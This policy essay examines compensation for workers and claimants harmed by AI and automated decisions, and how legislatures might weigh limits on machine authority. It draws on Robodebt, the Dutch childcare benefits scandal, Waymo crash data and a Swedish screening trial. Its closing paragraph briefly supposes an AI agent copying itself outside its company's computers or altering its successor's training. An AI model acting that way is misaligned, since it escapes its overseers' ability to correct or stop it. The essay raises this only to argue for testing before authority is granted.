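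When trade causes such losses, they can last for years. *AI Will Displace American Workers* (Frazier, 2024) gives the example of Galesburg, Illinois, which lost a Maytag factory in the early 2000s and saw its median household income fall by 27% between 1999 and 2013. Labour economist Guy Berger expects AI to have similar effects on a smaller scale. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, he doubts that it will cause persistent mass unemployment but expects costly transitions and lower wages for many affected workers.

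There are reasons to compensate a bookkeeper who loses work to AI, despite the objection that a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop gets nothing. The public gains from allowing this kind of competition, and it seems unfair for a few people to bear most of the losses. People who expect those losses also have good reason to oppose useful technology.

This argument does not justify paying the bookkeeper more than someone whose factory moved abroad, because both have the same rent to pay. It supports schemes open to anyone who loses work. These schemes also remove the need to prove that AI caused a particular loss, something economists have not managed to do even with millions of payroll records.

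### Who would pay and who would receive

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layoff disclosure** | Employers, in paperwork | Officials, who get data | All workers |
| **Severance and union agreements** | Employers | Staff who lose their jobs | New entrants and the self-employed |
| **Wage insurance** | Taxpayers | People who take a worse-paid job | People who find no job, and new entrants |
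| **Retraining** | Taxpayers and donors | People who enrol | People who cannot afford time to study |
| **Taxes on automation or AI** | Firms and their customers | Whoever the legislature chooses | Anyone it leaves out |
| **Public shares in AI companies** | Shareholders or taxpayers | Every resident equally | People with unusually large losses |
| **Licences for training data** | AI developers | Copyright holders | Workers who never published anything |

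### Layoff notices that mention AI

Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers announcing a mass layoff or plant closing to tell the state whether it is related to their use of AI or another technological change. The law firm Paul Hastings explains that this adds to the notice federal law already requires, generally from employers with at least 100 staff. The new rule covers layoffs in which AI was only a contributing factor, according to an interpretation in the National Law Review.

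Since 2025, New York has asked employers that give notice of layoffs whether the layoffs are related to AI. Giella reports that no employer's notice cited AI in the following year. Perhaps AI caused none of those layoffs, but employers also have little reason to admit it if it did. Answering yes may bring bad publicity, and an employer that wrongly answers no is unlikely to be caught, because "related to" is so vague.

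From July 2027, California will require employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the new law leaves the existing 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an earlier version would have required 90 days' notice once automation eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer.

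An extra month's notice would have helped a laid-off worker more than knowing whether AI was the cause. Disclosing the cause of layoffs compensates nobody, and it misses the main effect found so far, reduced graduate hiring, which involves no layoff to report. A statistical agency could fill this gap by regularly asking a sample of employers which vacancies they no longer advertise and which tasks AI now does. Employers would answer more honestly if their replies were confidential and had no consequences for them.

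### Severance, wage insurance and retraining

Severance pay is the most direct remedy because the employer that saves money by cutting jobs pays the workers who lose them. British law requires it after two years' service, but US federal law does not. Unions can bargain for more. In 1960, employers at ports on the US West Coast agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for dockworkers' early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and in return the union let them introduce machinery. The agreement worked because the dockworkers could close the ports. Bookkeepers whom software can quickly replace have much less bargaining power, and unions rarely represent people who have not yet been hired.

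Wage insurance pays part of the difference between someone's old wage and a lower new one. If it covered half, each bookkeeper in the example would receive £4,000 a year. Paying all ten for two years would cost £80,000, a sixth of what the automation saved in that time.

The United States tried this for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade and earned less than $50,000 in their new ones. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found in a 2024 study that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. They also estimated that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

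Wage insurance, unlike unemployment benefit, continues after someone accepts a job. It may encourage people to take a poor job too quickly, and it does nothing for a graduate with no previous wage. Congress let the American programme lapse in 2022, so restarting it and opening it to anyone who loses a job would be a sensible first step.

The evidence on retraining is mixed. Frazier describes the record of American programmes as spotty and warns that AI could learn a worker's new skill soon after they do. A video game artist who switches from 2D to 3D design, for example, may gain only a few months or years. Programmes that work with employers to train people for specific vacancies have done better. Katz and colleagues' review of randomised trials found that some of these programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%.

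Limited money is another constraint. RAISE US, a group that works with states on AI and jobs, started with more than $500 million for education and training, according to CT Mirror's *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs* (2026). Even if that money covered only the 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026, it would come to about $3,500 per job.

### Should governments tax automation?

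In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government able to tax incomes and purchases freely should not tax the machines firms use in production. Such a tax makes production less efficient, which leaves less to share. On this view, the government should let an accounting firm replace its bookkeepers with AI, then tax those who gain from the change to compensate those who lose.

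Real governments cannot tax every kind of income at its own ideal rate, so later economists found a case for a modest tax on robots. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) argued for taxing robots only until the people who had already trained for routine jobs retired. Costinot and Werning (2022) estimated that the best rate was between 1% and 3.7%. Both studies concern robots or routine work, so their numbers may not apply to AI that can do professional jobs.

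A stronger argument is that tax systems already tax machines less than labour. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5% but equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a bookkeeper earns £30,000 and software that does the same work costs £35,000. A 30% tax on her employment brings her cost to £39,000, while a 5% tax on the software brings its cost to £36,750. The firm replaces her even though the software is more expensive before tax. If both were taxed at 30%, the software would cost £45,500 and she would keep her job.

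Equal taxes would not save the ten bookkeepers' jobs in the earlier example, because software that costs £6,000 per job would still cost only £7,800 with a 30% tax. This is an advantage, since equal taxes discourage only automation that saves little and raise revenue from the rest. The government could also equalise taxes by cutting those on employment, but it would then have less money to compensate anyone.

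A special tax on AI use has more practical problems. Officials would have to decide whether a spam filter or a spreadsheet counts as AI, and the tax would also fall on tools that help people do their jobs better. Firms could avoid it by buying AI services from abroad. Frazier suggests taxing AI developers, companies that adopt AI rapidly, or both, to pay for emergency support after sudden layoffs. A broad tax on profits might raise the same money without requiring a definition of AI, though companies can shift profits abroad too.

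### Public shares and payment for training data

A government could own part of AI companies and distribute the returns, instead of taxing the companies. In 2021 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, into a national fund. Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025, from a fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu found that this dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

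The payments might be small unless the fund were very large. If AI companies were worth $10 trillion, a fund that held 5% of their shares and paid out 4% of its value each year would distribute $20 billion a year, or about $59 for each American. It would pay more if AI companies came to dominate the economy, which is when people would need it most. But a government that owned the shares would also profit from weak limits on AI, so the fund's managers should have no influence over regulation.

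Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report his argument that plentiful jobs let workers demand better pay and conditions. Of the proposals here, this one would do the most for young people who have never been hired, provided the new jobs pay enough to live on.

Some people have a more specific claim on AI companies, because their writing, pictures or code trained the systems that now compete with them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites research that found 21% fewer online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and 17% fewer for image creation after image generators appeared. The paper proposes collective licensing, in which an organisation collects fees from developers and divides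 them among creators, much as similar organisations do for music.

The largest payment so far for such claims came in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. But the settlement concerned pirated copies. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission. A general licence fee of $1 billion a year, divided among 100 million works, would come to $10 per work.

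Licensing is therefore better understood as payment for using someone's work than as compensation for a lost job. A novelist whose sales are rising would be paid, but a bookkeeper who never published anything would not.

### The case for making people cheaper to hire

City Journal's *“Pro-Worker AI” Means Deregulation* takes the opposite approach. It argues that employers choose AI over people partly because employment law makes people expensive to employ. In its example, compulsory benefits, insurance and payroll taxes add about 40% to the cost of employing a New York paralegal on $80,000 a year, even if she would rather have the job than the benefits. The article proposes making sick leave and family leave optional, relying less on payroll taxes and reducing the influence of unions. It rejects taxes on automation as impractical and harmful to growth.

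The article's point about payroll taxes is sound and fits the evidence that taxes favour software. The rest of the proposal would help in fewer cases than the article suggests. The paralegal costs $112,000 with the extra 40% and $80,000 without it. Removing the full 40% would save her job only if an equally good AI system cost between those two amounts. If the system cost $20,000, she would lose both the benefits and the job.

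Deregulation would also make workers more competitive by taking away their own protections. An employer that no longer had to provide sick leave would save money on every paralegal, including those it never planned to replace. Cutting payroll taxes and replacing the lost revenue from other sources would make hiring cheaper without removing those protections.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

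Governments have paid large sums for wrongful automated decisions, but slowly. The two best-known cases involved much simpler technology than today's AI, so they show how institutions handle mass errors but not how often modern systems make them.

Robodebt, the Australian scheme described earlier, spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed a benefit. The program would count A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had none, and might calculate that the state had overpaid her. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from several years earlier.

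The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on this method was unlawful. It later refunded more than A$700 million and settled a class action for another A$112 million, which averaged less than A$300 each for roughly 400,000 people. In September 2025, nine years after the mass notices began, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

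In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in their childcare benefit claims. It read the law so strictly that a parent who could not document a small payment might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. From 2013 a statistical model chose applications for officials to check, and for years it used nationality as an indicator. Officials demanded the repayments, so the harm came from the law and their conduct as well as from the model.

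The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. Those payments alone total over €1.2 billion, excluding debt relief and further damages.

A flat sum spares people from proving exactly what they lost, which is useful when records are old or missing. But it overpays a parent who lost €2,000, while one who lost €80,000 still has to prove the rest. Many Dutch parents have waited years to have those further losses assessed. Australia's refunds were closer to the amounts people had paid, but at first they included almost nothing for distress or lost opportunities. A government could combine the two approaches by refunding recorded payments automatically and adding a modest flat sum for distress.

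### Who has to prove the mistake

Normally, whoever demands money has to prove that they are owed it. Robodebt in effect reversed this rule by making people disprove debts that the state had not established. But the usual rule works against victims who seek compensation, because they must prove that there was a fault and that it caused them a loss, while the company or agency has most of the evidence.

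The EU has eased this burden for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. If an app miscalculates a diabetic's insulin dose and she ends up in hospital, she has to show only that the app was defective and that the defect injured her, not that the developer was careless.

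A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the app was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. A breach of mandatory safety rules also creates a presumption of a defect, but this will help claimants less at first because the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

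The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. If software wrongly rejects someone for a job or a loan, they therefore cannot claim under the directive.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output, though the claimant would still have had to prove the loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

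Bryan and Teodoridis point out that overly strict liability can discourage useful inventions, because a developer pays for the harm its product causes but does not capture all the benefits. This concern is serious for a new medical tool but much weaker for an employer that uses ordinary software to sort CVs, since the employer can check a sample of rejections at little cost.

### Why a missed job usually goes unpaid

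Daniel, the applicant from the earlier example, lost his chance of a job as a warehouse supervisor because software overlooked three years of his experience. Suppose a correct score would have put him on a shortlist of 20 equally good candidates, giving him a 5% chance of the job. Suppose also that the job would have paid him €6,000 a year more than he earns now, and that he would have stayed for three years. The job would then have been worth €18,000 to him, so his 5% chance of getting it was worth €900.

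A rejected applicant who had a 5% chance of getting the job will receive nothing from a court that requires a chance above 50%. French courts can compensate people for a lost chance, but an award of €900 may not cover a lawyer's fees. The GDPR gives him a right to compensation if its rules are broken, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must prove actual damage as well as the breach.

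If the same software does this to 1,000 applicants with similar chances, about 50 of them will miss out on a job and together lose €900,000, but nobody can tell which 50. The employers may not notice either, because they filled every post with someone else.

A collective claim can overcome some of these problems. In a case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, a US court has let people over 40 pursue an age discrimination claim together. An employment lawyer quoted by Giella says employers remain responsible even when such claims are brought against suppliers. But discrimination law helps only if the software disadvantages a protected group. Daniel's problem was a former employer's old name, which has nothing to do with his age, sex or ethnicity.

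Legislators could instead set a fixed payment for a proven error in a consequential decision, as EU law does for some cancelled flights. To receive a payment of, say, €500, Daniel would have to show that the software had misread his CV, but not that he would have got the job. If 1,000 applicants proved such errors, the employers would owe €500,000, which would give them good reason to test the software before using it. The payment would work only if employers also had to tell applicants what the software had recorded about them, since most applicants would otherwise never discover the mistake.

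## How are the benefits and risks of a limit weighed?

A limit on what an AI system may decide prevents some mistakes and causes others, and it costs time and money. To judge whether a limit is worthwhile, a legislature can estimate what a year of decisions would cost if a machine made them alone, if people made them alone, and if the two shared the work:

**yearly cost = errors × cost of each error + review + delay + chance of a large correlated failure × its cost**

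Wrongful refusals and wrongful awards need separate estimates. The last term covers the rare year in which one fault causes errors in a large share of the cases.

Negligence law makes a similar comparison. Someone who could have prevented an injury is generally liable if the precaution would have been a small burden compared with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. Blycha and colleagues apply this test to AI agents and argue that a responsible director could not deploy an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority, because an agent acting at scale without review can do serious harm.

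### A hundred thousand claims

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims a year. A wrongful refusal does €2,000 of harm, and each review by an official costs €40. A machine alone wrongly refuses 3% of claims, and officials alone wrongly refuse 5%. In a mixed arrangement, the machine approves 80,000 claims and proposes to refuse 20,000. Officials review only the proposed refusals and correct half of the machine's errors.

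| | Wrongful refusals | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone** | 3,000 | €6 million | None | €6 million |
| **Human alone** | 5,000 | €10 million | €4 million | €14 million |
| **Mixed** | 1,500 | €3 million | €0.8 million | €3.8 million |

The mixed arrangement is cheapest because officials spend their time on claims where someone could lose money. Laws that let software approve a request but not refuse it work the same way. Review pays for itself here if officials correct at least 400 of the machine's 3,000 errors, or about 13%, without overturning sound refusals. If they accept every proposal without checking it, review would add €0.8 million to the machine's costs without correcting any errors.

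The table leaves out the cost of delay. If a human decision takes three weeks longer and each week of waiting costs a claimant €10, having people decide every claim adds €3 million, and having them review only the proposed refusals adds €0.6 million. Including these costs does not change the ranking.

### One bad year in twenty

Now suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a fault that makes the machine wrongly refuse another 27,000 claims. That adds an average of 1,350 wrongful refusals a year. At €2,000 each, they cost €2.7 million, which brings the machine's total to €8.7 million, still well below the human total of €14 million.

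A refusal in a mass failure may do much more harm than an ordinary one, because thousands of people appeal at once and some wait years for their money. The Dutch government offered recognised victims of its childcare benefits scandal at least €30,000 each. If each refusal in a mass failure costs that much, the expected cost is €40.5 million a year. This raises the machine's total to €46.5 million, more than three times the human total.

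Officials become the cheaper choice when each extra refusal costs more than about €5,900, though this threshold depends on how likely the failure is. If each extra refusal costs €2,000, the yearly chance of failure must exceed about 15% before officials are cheaper. At €30,000, a 1% chance is enough.

Human review might not solve this problem. If officials corrected half of the extra refusals, the mixed arrangement would still cost about €24 million at €30,000 each. They would have to correct about three-quarters to bring the cost below €14 million.

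Monitoring could help more. In the bad year the machine would propose 47,000 refusals instead of 20,000, and a manager who compared monthly totals would probably notice. Stopping the machine after one month would cut the extra refusals from 27,000 to about 2,250. The expected cost would fall to about €3.4 million, and the machine alone would again be cheaper than officials, at €9.4 million. But monthly totals would not show a fault that wrongly refused some people and wrongly approved an equal number of others.

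The comparison also favors officials too much, because it assumes that they never make the same mistake as one another. In the Dutch scandal, officials applied the same harsh reading of the law to tens of thousands of families.

Nobody knows the true chance of a mass failure, and a clean record is little help in estimating it. A machine with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 36% chance of running for twenty years without a failure. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) warns that methods for quantifying AI risk are immature, and that organisations have incentives to underestimate the risk whenever they have discretion. An office could therefore publish the chance of failure at which it would change its mind, which is 1% in the €30,000 case. Outsiders can argue about whether the risk is above or below 1% more easily than they can check an exact estimate.

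### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis brake and turn without anyone's approval, and they provide some of the best measurements of what happens when a machine decides alone. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published a study of Waymo, the largest operator. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

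Comparing driverless cars with human drivers was difficult mainly because companies must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted a crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, but not one where somebody complained of pain and then left. This left only 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little.

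Waymo's own comparison covers 271 million miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of about 58). For the injury figure, Waymo kept its own minor crashes in the count and raised the human figure to allow for unreported ones. The two methods correct for under-reporting differently but reach almost the same result, which makes it more credible. Both still depend on the crash reports that companies file.

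The crash data for driverless cars are limited. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS study did not cover freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. At the average American rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few to compare fatal crashes reliably. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates.

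The gap in the freeway data soon mattered. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 and that another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The state barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo later issued one recall for cars entering closed freeway lanes and another for cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each recall seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents in about six weeks, none of which caused a collision or injury.

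A fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, whereas a human who ignores a police signal is driving only one car. One update can correct every car, if it works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the whole fleet. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it.

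California barred Waymo's cars only from freeways, though it could have barred them from every road. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3 fewer injury crashes per million miles on city streets than human drivers do. If people drove 10 million of those miles themselves, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. The true number would be lower because some passengers would take a bus. Limiting the ban to freeways avoided most of these extra crashes.

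### Breast screening and bail

Swedish breast screening provides stronger evidence because the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women, randomly assigned them to screening with or without an AI system. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas.

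The trial's main measure was how many cancers appeared between screenings, since some of these are cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and was equally good at recognising healthy women with or without it.

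*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that using the AI system in the trial also cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Removing the second reading from every scan would have saved 50%, so the system must have sent nearly nine scans in ten to a single radiologist. The trial therefore supports letting AI decide how many radiologists read a scan, but it does not show what would happen if none did.

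In a well-known 2018 study of bail, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on data from more than 750,000 New York defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. They estimated by simulation that following its predictions could cut such failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them, so the researchers used the fact that similar cases went to strict and lenient judges. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, and had the program choose which of them to jail until as many people were jailed as under a strict judge. They could then compare the results of the program's choices with the strict judge's results.

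Judges do not have to follow a prediction. From 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. The New York figures show what a program might achieve if it had the authority to decide, and a court gains less than that by only showing judges a score.

### How governments do the sums

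Canada bases the limit on an estimate of harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire about each system before using it. The questionnaire score places the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
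| **II** | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| **III** | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human |
| **IV** | Very high and irreversible | A human |

According to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*, a guide to Canadian AI rules, federal institutions operate more than 300 automated decision systems, and older ones had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the latest version of the directive. Etemad places visa application sorting at Level III, which also requires outside experts to review the system.

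The directive has the advantage of making officials think about harm before they buy a system. But departments score their own systems, and the questionnaire gives credit for safeguards. A system that scores 55% would be at Level III, but strong safeguards can lower its score enough to put it at Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department gets the credit before anyone has seen them in use.

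The levels are also based on how much a decision matters, even if people wouldn't make it better than a machine. In the claims example, a Level III rating would require officials to decide all 100,000 claims, including the 80,000 that the machine would approve. Review would cost €4 million instead of €0.8 million. The extra €3.2 million would be worth spending only if officials found enough wrongful approvals.

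The EU's AI Act relies less on numbers. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. They must describe who is affected, what harm is likely, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, and then notify the regulator. This duty, like the others that were postponed, will apply from December 2027.

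The assessment under Article 27 does not have to compare the system with human decisions, and a bad result does not by itself prohibit the system. Ordinary private employers do not have to carry out an assessment, so the company that rejected Daniel, the warehouse applicant, would be exempt. The assessment is mainly useful as a record. If a benefits office wrote that its program might mishandle irregular earnings and then did nothing, a court or journalist could later ask why.

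In 2024, California's privacy agency estimated that its privacy rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After the agency narrowed the rules in 2025, the estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. These figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so they do not show the cost of the rules on automated decisions. The benefits that the agency expressed in dollars came largely from preventing cybercrime, and it described the value of fairer decisions only in words. The totals are therefore almost no help in judging whether the rules on automated decisions were worthwhile.

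Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the state $56,286 in the first year and nothing extra afterwards. It predicted few court cases because it assumed companies would obey the law. A fiscal note like this covers only the state's budget, so it gives no figure for what businesses would pay or what rejected applicants would gain.

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, was right to criticise Colorado for not estimating the costs to businesses, but did not also ask for an estimate of the harm prevented, without which any rule looks wasteful.

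Even if nobody can estimate the benefits of a limit, a regulator can calculate how large they would have to be to match its costs. Suppose Colorado's rules cost businesses $20 million a year and a wrongful rejection costs an applicant $2,000. The rules would break even if they prevented 10,000 wrongful rejections a year in a state of about six million people. A legislator can judge whether that is plausible and revise that judgment as complaints and audits arrive.

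### What resists counting

**Dignity.** The formula leaves out the value some people place on having a human hear their case, even if the outcome is the same. In the claims example, human decisions cost €8 million more than the machine's, or €80 per claim. A legislature can ask whether a hearing is worth €80 to each claimant, though the figure doesn't settle the question. An office could also test how much people value a hearing by letting them choose between an instant answer and a three-week wait for an official, but those who need the money urgently would have to take the instant answer however much they valued a hearing.

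**Lost skills.** A health service can measure a loss of skill, but usually only after it has happened. In 2025 researchers reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole fall. In the formula, the size of the loss depends on how often doctors must work without the system. A hospital whose system fails one day a year loses little, but if a supplier went bankrupt, every examination would be less reliable until the doctors recovered their skill.

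Adding up euros treats a €2,000 loss as the same for everyone. British Treasury guidance allows losses to poorer people to be given more weight. By its usual method, €2,000 taken from someone with half the typical income counts as about €4,900. If the machine's 3,000 errors all fell on such people, while officials' errors fell on people with typical incomes, the machine's total would rise from €6 million to almost €15 million, slightly more than the officials' €14 million. If all the errors on both sides fell on poorer people, the weighting would increase the machine's advantage, because officials make more errors.

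**Small chances of catastrophe.** Suppose a decision by an AI system might kill a million people. A yearly chance of one in ten thousand means 100 expected deaths a year, and a chance of one in ten million means 0.1. No record of past decisions can show which estimate is right, yet the first would justify an expensive limit and the second might not. Caetano and colleagues' warning about incentives applies especially here, because the company that would profit from the lower estimate often has the best information.

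### Precaution, expiry dates and staged permission

One response to such uncertainty is precaution. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where serious or irreversible environmental damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stricter version would prohibit a use until its developer proves it safe. In the claims example, a legislature that considered only the worst year would compare €816 million for the machine with €14 million for officials and choose officials, however unlikely the failure was.

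The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution gives no guidance when both choices are dangerous. Keeping driverless cars off city streets until someone proves them safe would prevent crashes caused by software but leave the driving to people, who crash more often. Supporters of such a ban can reply that human crashes are a familiar risk, while a software fault could affect thousands of cars at once. That reply justifies limiting how many cars run the same untested update, but it hardly justifies banning all driverless cars.

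The case for precaution is strongest when the worst outcome is irreversible, its probability is unknown and people give up little by waiting. A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons meets all three conditions. The case is weaker for requiring two radiologists to read every scan, because the Swedish trial measured what women would lose by waiting.

Cost-benefit analysis works well for the radiologists' case. It also exposes assumptions that a general appeal to safety can hide, such as how often reviewers correct a mistake. But a precise total can rest on a guess. Changing the estimated cost of each refusal in a mass failure from €2,000 to €30,000 would reverse the recommendation, and a minister who read only the summary might not realize that it depended on that estimate.

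Expiry dates let a legislature act on a guess and revisit it later. If a limit has an expiry date, the machine gains authority unless lawmakers renew the limit. This suits a limit that rests on an error rate, like the one on reading scans. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, it is safer to put the expiry date on the machine's permission, because the machine would then lose authority if the legislature deadlocked, leaving people in charge.

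A date also helps only if someone collects the evidence before then. Teoh and colleagues say that reading crash reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow, and IIHS wants a national system for reporting crashes and mileage. Lawmakers could make such reporting a condition of the permission.

Staged permission goes further and ties a system's authority to its results. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system under controlled conditions before wider use. A regulator can also move a company back a stage, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways after a series of incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter)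 adds that the company then stopped freeway rides in every city, though the state's order covered only California.

A regulator needs to know how many cases each stage should cover. If a system makes no serious error in a number of independent cases, its true error rate is probably below three divided by that number. So 300 cases without an error suggest a rate below 1%, and 3,000 suggest a rate below 0.1%. The Swedish trial shows why it helps to wait for more cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the interim results for the first 80,033 women were 6.1 cancers found per thousand with AI and 5.1 without. That difference could still have been due to chance. The later figures, 6.4 and 5.0, showed a clear advantage for AI.

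A trial would have to run for about sixty years without a mass failure to rule out a 5% yearly chance of one. Until then, a cap on the number of cases limits the damage. If the benefits machine decides only 10,000 of the 100,000 claims, a mass failure causes 2,700 extra refusals instead of 27,000. At €30,000 per refusal, the office's expected total cost is about €17 million a year, compared with €14 million for officials alone and €46.5 million for the machine alone. The extra €3 million or so is the cost of learning how the machine performs.

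Staged permission works only if mistakes at the first stage can be corrected. A regulator can take a self-driving car off the freeway after eleven incidents, none of them a collision. But if an AI agent has copied itself outside its company's computers or altered its successor's training, nobody may be able to move it back a stage. For such decisions, the regulator needs evidence from tests in which the agent cannot cause the harm, and should withhold the authority until those tests are informative enough.
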